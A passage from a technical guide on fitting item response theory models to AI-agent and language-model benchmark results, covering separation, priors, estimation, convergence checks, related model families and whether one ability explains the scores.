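Suppose ten agents have abilities from −1.35 to 1.35 in steps of 0.3, and the four strongest solve a task while the other six fail. If we set the difficulty at 0.3, halfway between the weakest agent that passed and the strongest that failed, every agent is on the correct side of the curve's midpoint, so a steeper curve raises the probability of each of the ten results.

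| Discrimination a | Likelihood of the ten results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

When every agent above some ability level solves a task and every agent below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as discrimination increases, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. It is rare in an exam taken by a thousand people, because some strong candidate usually slips and some weak one gets lucky, but it is common with ten agents. A task that only the best agent solves is also separated, and hard scientific benchmarks have many such tasks.

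A program will still return a discrimination estimate for a separated task, but the estimate comes from the prior. One common choice is a lognormal prior, which treats the logarithm of a as normally distributed around zero. For the ten results on the task above, the most probable discrimination is about 1.7 if that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4.0 if the standard deviation is 1. (Both figures hold b at 0.3 and take the peak on the logarithmic scale.) If the analyst uses no prior and only forbids values above 5, the same ten results give an estimate of 5.

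Discriminations in an IRT fit to Humanity's Last Exam reached such a cap, at 5. A cap is arguably the worst of the three options because it makes the tasks with the least certain estimates look the most valuable. At its own difficulty, a task with a = 5 gives 25 times as much information as a task with a = 1, so a program that selects tasks by information will select it early. The number of discriminations at or near the cap is the first thing to check in a published 2PL fit.

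### Priors and shrinkage

Priors also help on ordinary tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests normal priors with mean 0 for abilities and difficulties, with a standard deviation of 1 for abilities and between 1 and 2 for difficulties. For discriminations, it suggests the lognormal prior with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about 95% of discriminations between 0.4 and 2.7.

A prior pulls each estimate towards the prior's centre. This effect, called shrinkage, is stronger when there is less data. A standard normal prior multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 / (1 + SE²). A difficulty of 2.0 estimated from 25 agents, with a standard error (SE) of 0.59, shrinks to about 1.5. With 1,000 agents, it would shrink only to 1.98. Shrinkage usually makes estimates more accurate on average, since an extreme result from a small sample is often partly luck. But it also compresses the hard end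 of the scale, which contains most of the tasks that new scientific agents work on.

The choice of prior matters most for tasks that no agent has solved. If twelve agents of average ability all fail a task, a difficulty prior with standard deviation 1 puts the task at 1.8 and one with standard deviation 2 puts it at 2.8. Both priors are within the recommended range. For a new agent with an ability of 1, the first fit predicts a 32% chance of success and the second 14%, and no result in the table favours either. Refitting with a wider prior shows which conclusions change, and these are worth reporting. When most tasks are hard, a prior centred on zero also pulls the difficulty estimates too low, so it is better to estimate the centre and spread of the difficulties from the data.

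The 1PL is the safer choice for most scientific-agent benchmarks. It assumes that all tasks have equal discrimination, which is surely false, but with 25 agents this assumption may well introduce less error than estimating a hundred slopes. A task that weak agents pass as often as strong ones may have a faulty grader. The 2PL can flag such a task by estimating a discrimination near zero, and the 1PL can't. However, the correlation between passing the task and the score on all the other tasks gives much the same warning without affecting the fit.

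A compromise is to fit a 2PL that also estimates how much discrimination varies across tasks. If the data contain little evidence that tasks differ in discrimination, the estimated spread shrinks towards zero and the model behaves like a 1PL. With a dozen agents, the estimates still depend on the prior for this spread, so this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

### Estimating the parameters

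The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates every ability and every difficulty together, adjusting them until the observed results are as probable as possible. It raises an agent's estimated ability whenever the agent has passed more tasks than the current parameters predict. But each new test-taker adds another unknown ability. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, explains that this biases the item parameters, especially discrimination. In *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, Briggs describes the discriminations as inflated.

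Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small once a benchmark has more than about 100 items, but this applies to tables with many test-takers. In a table with 12 agents and hundreds of tasks, the roles of agents and tasks are reversed, because each new task adds an unknown that must be estimated from only 12 results. Since the Rasch formula treats agents and tasks symmetrically, the bias then affects the abilities, making their spread too wide by a factor of roughly 12/11, or 9%. The ranking doesn't change, but the gaps between agents look larger than they are.

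Marginal maximum likelihood fits the items without also estimating each agent's ability. It assumes that agents come from a population with, say, normally distributed abilities, and averages over that population. The program first calculates how plausible each ability on a grid of values is for each agent, given the current difficulties. It then adjusts each difficulty until the expected number of passes matches the observed number. Suppose 10 of 25 agents passed a task and the current difficulty implies 12.5 passes. The difficulty is too low, and if the sum of p(1 − p) over the agents is 5.2, the first correction raises it by 2.5 / 5.2, or 0.48. The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

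The item estimates approach the true values as the number of test-takers grows, but 15 is too few to rely on this. The method also assumes that abilities are normally distributed, whereas a panel of five old open-weight models and ten recent frontier agents has two clusters with a gap between them. For the 1PL, conditional maximum likelihood avoids the normality assumption. It considers only which tasks an agent passed given how many it passed, so the abilities drop out of the formula. This doesn't work for the 2PL.

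Bayesian sampling draws thousands of complete sets of parameters, and sets that agree better with the data and the priors are drawn more often. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty. This method has an advantage over the others for small tables because uncertainty about an item's difficulty automatically carries over to the abilities that depend on it.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulated tables, where the true parameters are known. They generated responses under three common IRT models, with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They then fitted the tables with four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (the usual form of Bayesian sampling), variational inference and a neural network. Across 18,000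 simulation conditions, they checked whether each method could finish and how reliable its rankings, predictions and item parameters were.

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones finished, but they could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the set of models was small or abilities did not follow a normal distribution. The simulated abilities included skewed, clustered and multi-peaked distributions, which Jiang and colleagues regard as typical of AI benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the neural estimator for very large benchmarks. It gives each item four parameters, the three of the 3PL plus a ceiling on the chance of success.

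Scientific-agent benchmarks have tens or hundreds of tasks, few enough for Bayesian sampling or marginal maximum likelihood, so they can avoid the weaknesses of methods built for tens of thousands of items. These classical methods may still be unreliable with 15 agents. Real agents' responses are also likely to fit an IRT model's assumptions less well than responses simulated from that model, which satisfy them by construction.

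An analyst can run the same kind of test on a single benchmark by treating the estimated parameters as true, simulating a few hundred tables with the same number of agents and tasks, and refitting the model to each one. If the refitted difficulties scatter by 0.7 around the values that generated them, the original estimates scatter by at least 0.7 around the true difficulties.

### Checking convergence and predictions

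A sampling program runs several independent chains of draws, and the first check is whether they agree. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, and values above about 1.05 are a warning. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the stored draws. If it is only a handful, the sample is useless even if the program stored thousands of draws. There should also be no divergent transitions, which are steps where the sampler's numerical simulation became inaccurate.

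Programs that search for a single best answer need a different check, since many report an answer even when none exists. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* describes a failed fit on a benchmark of 15 models. The 1PL converged and preserved the ranking of the models exactly, but a 2PL with a penalty pulling discriminations toward 1 had still not converged after two million function evaluations. Its discriminations looked reasonable, with a mean of 0.67 and a maximum of 1.70, but the abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. At the mean discrimination, the best and worst models would differ in their odds of success by a factor of about 70 million.

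This is another form of the separation problem. The likelihood improves as a(θ − b) grows, so with a held down, the program spread out θ and b instead. Plausible discriminations are therefore not enough to show that the fit is sound. When the estimated abilities span more than about ten units, the data have almost always failed to determine the model's parameters.

A fitting program can converge on a model that describes the agents poorly, so the model has to be tested by prediction. The standard test is to hide a random 20% of the cells, fit the model to the rest, and predict the hidden results. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual result. If the model gives an agent a 0.8 probability of passing, the prediction scores −0.22 if the agent passes and −1.61 if it fails, while a prediction of 0.5 scores −0.69 either way. Repeating this with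 a different fifth hidden each time tests every cell once. The same procedure can be used to choose the width of a prior or to decide between the 1PL and the 2PL.

A sensible baseline for the comparison is each task's pass rate among the other agents. On most benchmarks this predicts much better than a coin flip, and an IRT model that can't beat it has learned nothing about the agents. If a cell holds several runs, all of them must be hidden together, or the model will be fitted to runs that largely reveal the hidden results.

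Hiding cells tests whether the model can fill gaps in a table, but most people want to use it for an agent that isn't there. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a stricter test, which fits the item parameters without certain agents, freezes those parameters, estimates each held-out agent's ability from a fraction of its results, and predicts the rest. The held-out agents can be a random fifth or all those released after some date. Splitting by date is harder and closer to real use, since the next agent tested will probably be stronger than most of the panel.

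### Twelve models and 25 benchmarks

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues used most of this procedure on a large scale to study gaps in the difficulty of 25 benchmarks. For the 21 non-agentic benchmarks, they chose 12 models to cover a wide range of ability. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They ran each model 32 times per problem on small contest sets such as AIME24, which has 30 mathematics problems, and four times per problem on most other benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

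Agentic tasks were too demanding for such a panel, so the team used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for four benchmarks, including the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which has 45 tasks. Each benchmark had results from between 15 and 66 models, with a single run per task.

Before fitting, the team screened each table with two measures. The information score is the average of 4p(1 − p) over models or over items, where p is the pass rate. It is low when most pass rates are near 0% or 100%, and it had to be at least 0.3. The inversion rate measures how often a model that is stronger overall does worse on an item than a weaker one, or how often a model does worse on an easier item than on a harder one. It had to be at most 0.3. All 25 tables passed. CORE-Bench's hardest level had information scores of 0.65 for models and 0.58 for items, and inversion rates of 0.19 and 0.14. Computing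 these four numbers takes minutes and is worth doing for any table.

The main fit used a 1PL model with standard normal priors on abilities and difficulties, a binomial model for repeated runs, and a fixed guessing rate on multiple-choice questions. Four chains each discarded 1,000 draws and kept 1,000. R-hat never exceeded 1.02, and no transitions diverged. Estimating the centre and spread of the priors instead gave nearly the same difficulties.

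To check that 12 models were enough, Sun and colleagues removed one at a time and refitted. The new difficulties correlated with the old at 0.993 on average, and at 0.972 for the least stable benchmark. These figures overstate the stability, because each refit uses 11 of the same 12 models. Even if a task's difficulty were pure noise, an average of 12 unrelated results, the two versions would correlate at √(11/12), or about 0.96. On the same simple reasoning, 0.993 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.84 between difficulties from two separate panels of 12. That is good enough for a broad picture of a benchmark but rather poor for the position of one task. Splitting the panel into two halves and comparing them would test stability more directly. The agentic benchmarks had no stability check.

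The team also compared the 1PL with the 2PL using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours models that make the data probable but penalises each parameter, with a penalty that grows with the amount of data. BIC favoured the 1PL on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, by 225 points on CORE-Bench and 659 on GPQA Diamond. It favoured the 2PL on the other four, but the sampler performed poorly on them. For Gaokao2023en, a set of Chinese exam questions, the 2PL had 983 divergent transitions and an effective sample size of 63.

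The 2PL won on three of the four benchmarks with 32 runs per cell and lost by only 4 points on the fourth. It lost on every benchmark with four runs or one. This suggests that tasks do differ in discrimination, but that most tables are too small to show it. Another possibility is that AI models are unusually good at particular problems, which 32 runs make visible and the more flexible 2PL can partly absorb. Sampling problems were also fairly mild on three of the four benchmarks where the 2PL won (AIME24 had two divergent transitions and an R-hat of 1.04). The argument for using the 1PL here is that the data are too limited to support a more complex model, which does not show that the 1PL is true.

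Similar caution applies to the models with two or three abilities that the team fitted to the 15 smaller benchmarks. Most had an R-hat far above 1.05. The two-ability model for CORE-Bench had an R-hat of 1.77 and an effective sample size of 6. Sun and colleagues reasonably conclude that these tables can't support stable multidimensional difficulties, but the results don't show that one ability is enough. Models with several abilities often have mirror-image solutions that fit equally well, and chains that settle on different ones will disagree in this way unless the analyst fixes the orientation of the axes.

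### Agents from the same family

All the standard errors so far assume that agents are independent, but many are not. The 12 models above came from eight providers, and three of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen group. *GIM* includes several compressed versions of Gemma 4, and runs of the same model at different levels of thinking. Leaderboards often list one model several times, with different scaffolds or reasoning budgets. Versions of one model share most of their training data, so they tend to have or lack the same obscure facts about a task.

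This is the problem of linked subproblems turned on its side: when siblings pass or fail a task together, the fit counts one event several times. The effective number of agents behind a difficulty is roughly

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents, k is the size of each family, and ρ is the correlation between siblings' results on a task once ability is taken into account. With 24 agents in six families of four and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 24 / 2.5, or 9.6. The best-case standard error of a difficulty rises from 0.41 to 0.65, while the software goes on reporting 0.41.

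Testing related agents can also inflate a task's estimated discrimination. In the example of ten agents, suppose the four that solved the task are one frontier model at four reasoning settings, and its training data happened to include the method the task requires. Because four strong agents passed and six weaker ones failed, the 2PL fit yields a very high discrimination estimate, even though the four passes show only that one model knew the method.

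Removing a whole family of related agents at a time will show how much the fitted difficulties depend on that family, and so will holding out whole families in the prediction test. Removing one agent at a time won't, because the rest of its family remains. For error bars, the analyst can build new panels by drawing families at random with replacement, refit the model to each, and see how much the difficulties vary. With five or six families the result is crude, but it usually reflects the uncertainty better than the printed standard error. Another quick check is to keep one member of each family and see which difficulties change.

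Sibling models still belong in the table when the goal is to compare them with each other. *GIM* distinguished the compressed versions of Gemma 4 on the ability scale although their plain averages were very similar. A comparison like this uses many tasks to measure a few agents, so the number of tasks limits it. For calibrating the tasks, a panel of 15 agents from 12 developers is probably more useful than a panel of 40 from five, and a report of an IRT fit should state the number of agents and the number of developers.

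## Checking whether one ability explains the results

A program that fits the 1PL or 2PL model estimates one ability per agent, with a standard error, whatever the data look like. Checking whether one ability is enough therefore requires a separate step.

### A dominant ability and a single ability

Saying that a benchmark measures one ability can mean that one ability dominates the results or that nothing else affects them. IRT assumes that nothing else affects them, but most of the published evidence supports only the claim that one ability dominates.

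Suppose agents have separate abilities for plotting and for model training, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.8. The average of the two abilities then accounts for 90% of the variance in ability, which is a strong general factor. But the gap between an agent's two abilities has a standard deviation of 0.63, and about one agent in nine has a gap of more than one unit. An agent with a one-unit gap might pass 50% of the plotting tasks and 73% of equally difficult training tasks, while a single θ would predict about 62% for both. This hardly matters for a rough ranking of agents, but it matters more when two agents are close or when a short test happens to contain mostly one kind of task.

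Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesize in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that language models share so much of their training, which is predicting internet text, that the resulting ability outweighs all others. This is probably a safer assumption for question sets than for agents that developers have trained further on particular kinds of work. They also point out that if all items measure one ability, success on any item should go with success on every other. Many negative correlations between tasks are therefore a warning that one ability may not explain the results, though a small panel will produce some by chance.

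### What each test can detect

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tasks and looks for a few underlying variables that could have produced them. Ordinary correlations cause trouble here because, for pass-or-fail results, they depend on how difficult the tasks are as well as on what the tasks share. A bank of easy and hard tasks can show a spurious second factor that reflects only difficulty. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this. It assumes a continuous, normally distributed score behind each task, with a pass whenever the score clears a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two hidden scores. Under a 2PL with one ability, it is approximately the product of the two tasks' loadings, where

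λ = a / √(a² + 2.9)

so a task with a = 1 has a loading of about 0.51.

Estimating tetrachoric correlations requires many agents. Suppose 3 of 25 agents solve one hard task and 3 solve another. If the tasks are unrelated, there is a 67% chance that no agent solves both, in which case the estimated correlation is −1.

Analysts usually decide how many factors are real with parallel analysis. It computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data with the same number of agents and tasks. With 25 agents and 100 tasks, random results produce a largest eigenvalue of about 9. If half the tasks were plotting and half were training, with the two abilities correlated at 0.8 as before, the second eigenvalue would be only about 7.5, and parallel analysis would keep one factor.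 By the same approximation (ordinary correlations, mid-difficulty tasks with a = 1), parallel analysis needs about 150 agents to detect the second ability. A one-factor result with 25 agents is therefore almost no evidence against a second ability.

Residual correlations are more economical. The analyst subtracts the correlations that the one-ability model implies and compares what is left within domains to what is left between them. Averaging over thousands of pairs removes some of the noise. But this only reveals abilities that follow the labels. If the real divide is between recalling facts and carrying out long calculations, and every domain contains both, the two averages will be about equal. (Leftover correlation between two particular tasks is a different problem, a failure of local independence.)

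Predicting held-out cells can also show whether models with two or three abilities do better than a model with one, and it needs no labels. The comparison requires a good one-ability model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing model safety. On held-out cells, a one-ability 2PL had an average prediction loss of 0.470, and a model with three abilities reduced it to 0.258. A one-ability 3PL, which adds a floor to each item's curve, had a loss of 0.322, so the floor alone achieved about 70% of the apparent gain from three abilities. The remaining gain is real, since every restart of the three-ability fit beat every restart of the 3PL.

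Related agents can also make extra abilities look useful. If the table includes other models from the same family, a second ability can encode the family's shared response patterns, which help predict hidden cells. Holding out whole families of agents prevents this.

The most intuitive test estimates a separate ability for each domain and correlates the estimates. Noise lowers these correlations even when there is only one ability. With tasks of a = 1 and b = 0 and abilities with a standard deviation of 1, pass rates on two sets of ten tasks would correlate at 0.68, and pass rates on two sets of 50 at 0.91. So a correlation of 0.7 between two domains of about ten tasks each is no evidence of two abilities. Tables simulated from the fitted one-ability model give the right baseline for this test and for all those above.

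### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson asked whether the eight subject labels of Humanity's Last Exam correspond to different abilities. Their study, which began as a Stanford course project, covers the text-only multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the exam, and the 29 language models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of them. The analysis excludes 85 questions that all 29 models failed, leaving 428.

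With so few models, the tetrachoric correlations were unusable for a standard factor analysis. Sharma and colleagues relied on four other results:

- McDonald's hierarchical omega, a measure of how far a general factor accounts for test scores, was 0.998 out of a possible 1.
- Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components of the response patterns.
- Residual correlations averaged −0.462 within subjects and −0.466 between them.
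- In the four subjects with at least 50 questions, separately fitted abilities correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87.

They concluded that the exam measures a single general reasoning factor and called omega their primary evidence. It is the weakest of the four. They computed it as

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

where the loadings λ come from the 2PL fit. The first term represents the general factor and the second represents noise in single questions. A proper hierarchical omega also needs a term for narrower factors, such as a chemistry factor, and this formula has none. Its loadings come from a model with one ability, so it cannot reveal a second.

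Omega mostly reflects the length of the test. If all 428 questions had a loading of only 0.3, which corresponds to a weak discrimination of about 0.5, the sum of the loadings (Σλ) would be 128.4 and omega would be 16,487 / (16,487 + 389), or 0.98. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, makes the general point that measurement error becomes extremely small on benchmarks this long, which does not show what they measure.

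The formula can overstate the general factor's share of the variance in total scores when the questions measure two abilities. Suppose half the questions measure one ability and half measure another, all with loadings of 0.7, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. A one-factor model would fit loadings of about 0.61 to all the questions. The formula would then put the general factor's share at 0.996, but the true share would be about 0.66.

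The fitted loadings were also too high. Depending on the random start, between 14% and 26% of the questions had discriminations above 5 before they were capped at 5, and a discrimination of 5 gives a loading of 0.98. With only 29 models, many of these high values come from separation. The inflated loadings, together with the use of ordinary correlations for pass-or-fail answers, explain why the residual correlations average −0.46 when they should be near zero. The comparison between the within-subject and between-subject averages may still be valid, because the distortion affects both.

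In a July 2026 revision, Sharma and colleagues dropped omega and added the missing baseline. They simulated hundreds of tables with 29 models and one ability, and others with two or three abilities at various correlations. In the one-ability tables, subject labels explained 3.1% of the variance on average, and more than 4.2% in only one table in twenty. The 3.5% in the real data is therefore typical of tables with one ability. The simulations also showed that the tests would have detected clearly distinct subject abilities, so the negative result is some evidence against them.

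A new measure, however, gave evidence against a single ability, showing that models' rankings change from subject to subject more than chance explains. For each pair of subjects, Sharma and colleagues correlated the models' ranks in one with their ranks in the other. The median correlation was 0.43, whereas a single ability would give about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the one-ability tables had a median that low.

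The revised evidence supports a dominant general ability with some smaller differences, but 29 models are too few to map those differences. Readers can reasonably distrust small gaps in a leaderboard's chemistry or physics scores, but the evidence does not show that the subjects are arbitrary slices of one ability. These findings also do not apply directly to agents, which have to use tools and recover from errors as well.

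### Low correlations between agentic tasks

For agentic benchmarks, the most accessible evidence is the correlation between tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a study of how to shorten agent benchmarks, reports an average correlation between pairs of tasks, across agents, of 0.10 for the hardest level of CORE-Bench (38 agents, 45 tasks), 0.12 for SciCode (24 agents, 65 tasks) and 0.30 for Terminal-Bench (101 agents, 89 tasks). Ndzomga treats higher values as a sign of a more homogeneous benchmark.

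These numbers look like a refutation of the single ability. If CORE-Bench tasks all measured the same thing, one might expect agents that pass one task to pass most of the others. But a single run is a noisy result. When an agent has a 50% chance on each of two tasks, it will often pass one and fail the other, however well the tasks agree about its ability. The expected correlation between two tasks with the same difficulty and discrimination is the variance of the agents' true chances divided by the variance of a pass-or-fail result:

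r = Var(P) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where P is an agent's chance of success and p̄ is its average over agents. The table gives the result for tasks that measure exactly one ability with a = 1.

| Standard deviation of ability | Task difficulty | Expected correlation, one run per task | Expected correlation, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
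| 1.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

In a perfectly unidimensional bank of mid-difficulty tasks, with b between −1 and 1 and an ability spread of one unit, the correlation between tasks averages about 0.16. Harder tasks correlate less, and SciCode's are mostly hard. Ndzomga found that only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%. SciCode's average correlation of 0.12 is therefore about what a single ability would give. CORE-Bench's 0.10 is too, if the agents are a little closer together in ability or the tasks discriminate a little less. These averages don't prove that one ability is enough, since several abilities could produce the same values.

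Terminal-Bench appears to be the most unidimensional of the three, but each of its cells averages five attempts, while most of the other benchmarks had a single run. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, which raises correlations. A single ability with a spread of one unit would give correlations of 0.40 to 0.51 between five-run averages of similar tasks, so Terminal-Bench's average correlation of 0.30 is, if anything, low. This could be because the agents are closer together in ability, the tasks are a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, or agents are unusually good at particular tasks. An average correlation can't distinguish these explanations. Splitting the tasks by type and comparing the correlations within and between types would be more informative.

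### Separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge and reasoning with separate sets of questions. They built environments for eight kinds of scientific work, including running molecular simulations, operating an atomic force microscope, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in solution. For each environment, experts wrote from about 20 to more than 100 questions on the facts needed and 20 to 25 on the reasoning needed. The researchers fitted a 2PL model to the factual questions to estimate each AI model's knowledge ability in each environment, and another to the reasoning questions to estimate its reasoning ability.

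A second model then predicted how often agents succeeded at the real tasks. Its core is

log-odds of success = α + βK · K + βR · R

where K and R are the agent's knowledge and reasoning abilities and α, βK and βR can differ for every environment and level of task scope. Further terms cover the scaffold, the detail of the tool descriptions and the individual task. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions by approximate leave-one-out prediction and chose this one. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the environment and scope for another 30.1%.

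This design suits the question well because it uses abilities measured outside the agentic tasks to predict success on them. But only three language models answered the questions: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. With three pass-or-fail answers per question, the standard error of each difficulty estimate is at least 1.15, and discrimination estimates are even less certain, so the item parameters come largely from the priors. The fitted reasoning ability is in effect a transformed count of correct answers.

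Having only three models is an even bigger problem in the second stage. Within one environment and scope, the formula fits the success rates of three models with an intercept and two slopes. Unless the three pairs of abilities lie on a line, these three coefficients can match any three rates exactly, even with shuffled ability values. The priors constrain the coefficients somewhat, but the 41.4% is still hard to distinguish from the effect of simply knowing which model ran. Ríos-García and colleagues use the figure mainly to argue that the base model matters more than the scaffold. To show that reasoning ability itself predicts success, they would have to predict the results of models left out of the fit, which takes many more than three models.

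Comparisons between environments are also uncertain. All three models appear weaker in knowledge of chemical synthesis than in knowledge of other fields, but each environment has its own questions, so the experts may have written harder ones for that field. Only the prior on question difficulty separates weaker ability from harder questions.

The agents' raw scores are more direct evidence. With the same tool-calling scaffold, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.60 on guided molecular simulation and GPT-4o scored 0.13, but GPT-4o led 0.85 to 0.78 on the simplest synthesis tasks. If a single ability explained the results and all discriminations were positive, the stronger agent would be at least as likely to pass every task, so a true reversal could not occur. But GPT-4o's lead in synthesis is small enough to be luck, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat both models in most environments, which fits a single ability.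 The scores are therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence of several abilities.

### General factors across collections of benchmarks

Other studies treat each benchmark's overall score as one variable and look for factors among these scores. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the luck, so correlations between benchmarks are much higher than those between tasks. Zhu (2026) summarises the earlier work in *One Capability or Many?*. Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests taken by 591 models, which points to a strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues found three factors with 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight with 60. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that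 explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

In Zhu's own study, two reasonable tests of the same data support different numbers of factors. The study covers 96 model configurations with scores on all of 12 benchmarks, four of which are proxies for paid professional or agentic work. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis retains one factor. But when Zhu hid each professional benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. The advantage held for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

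This disagreement can arise because a modest second ability can improve predictions even though it has almost no chance of passing the comparison with random data. Twelve standardised benchmarks have 12 units of variance, and the first component leaves about 2.5 units for the other 11 components. To exceed the result from random data with the same dimensions, a second factor would need an eigenvalue of roughly 1.5, more than half of the remaining variance.

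Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used item-level data to compare six factor structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, including GPQA. They scored each structure on held-out results by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. A single factor reached 0.90. A bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark, reached 0.95. Six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95, but that structure cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate. Allowing the six abilities to correlate lowered the AUC to 0.73, so a more flexible structure does not always predict better.

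Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general factor is strong and stable, but that strict unidimensionality does not hold. The benchmark names are only a partial guide to the other abilities, since flexible structures still fitted well after items were randomly reassigned to benchmarks.

Ignoring the other abilities can badly distort the rankings of some models. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scores in different subjects had a median correlation of 0.916. In most subjects, the ranking of models was nearly the same as the general ranking, but in college mathematics the rank correlation with the general ranking was only 0.442. When Xie and colleagues used a single ability for all the subjects, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

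The college mathematics figure should be read with some caution. Half of the models with known sizes have about 7 billion parameters. Models that small may largely be guessing on hard four-option questions, and the 2PL has no guessing parameter to account for this. About 98% of the models are community variants of a few base models, so the panel is much less varied than its size suggests.

### A wide range of agents hides differences at the top

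A panel with both very weak and very strong agents will nearly always show a dominant factor, because the weak agents fail almost every task and the strong ones pass most of them. That factor can be much smaller among the strongest agents, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

In the plotting and training example, restricting the panel to strong agents nearly halves the general factor's share of the variance, even though the tasks stay the same. In the full panel, the average of an agent's two abilities has a variance of 0.9 and the contrast between them has a variance of 0.1, so the general factor's share is 90%. If the panel includes only strong agents whose average ability has a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of the average falls to 0.09. The contrast still has a variance of 0.1, since a strong agent can also be lopsided, so the general factor's share falls to 47%.

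Several results fit this account. Zhu found that release date alone explained half of the variance in the first factor, and removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports Krakauer's analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. One component explained up to 92% of the variance through early 2024, but its share fell to roughly 64% as models specialised for reasoning appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on one capability scale that predicts benchmark scores well, but also cites Burnham's analysis, which found a second component. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to combine strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

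In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by their estimated general factor. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. Part of that reshuffling is probably noise, since the top 40 or so models have similar scores. The new ranking also adjusts for who submitted each model and how it was trained.

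The Humanity's Last Exam study has a related limitation. Its questions provide most of their information near θ = −0.35 and much less above zero, where the strongest models are, so they would be poorly suited to detecting any differences in those models' relative strengths across subjects.

Measuring the agents of interest on more tasks is more practical than rerunning the tests on the strongest third of the panel, which would include only eight of the 25 agents. Showing that one agent's two abilities differ by 0.63 units, the typical gap in the example, takes about 80 tasks in each domain even in the best case, where the agent has an even chance on every task and the difficulties are known exactly. SciCode has 80 problems in total across several sciences, so each science has fewer than 80.

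### Fitting several abilities

The 2PL extends to several abilities by adding a term for each:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Dθ_D − d)))

Here D is the number of abilities, θ₁ to θ_D are the agent's abilities, a₁ to a_D are the task's discriminations on them, and d sets how hard the task is. With one ability, d equals a·b and the formula is the ordinary 2PL. The bifactor model is the special case in which each task has nonzero discriminations on only the general ability and one specific ability.

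In this formula, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. With a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 1, agents with abilities (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have a 73% chance of passing. That may be wrong for scientific work done in stages, where an agent that cannot install a paper's software never gets to use its knowledge of statistics. A model that multiplies a separate chance for each ability suits such work better. Under that model, an agent with a 95% chance on the statistics and a 10% chance on the installation would pass only 9.5% of the time. Such models are harder to fit, and for a benchmark with scored stages it is easier to analyse each stage separately.

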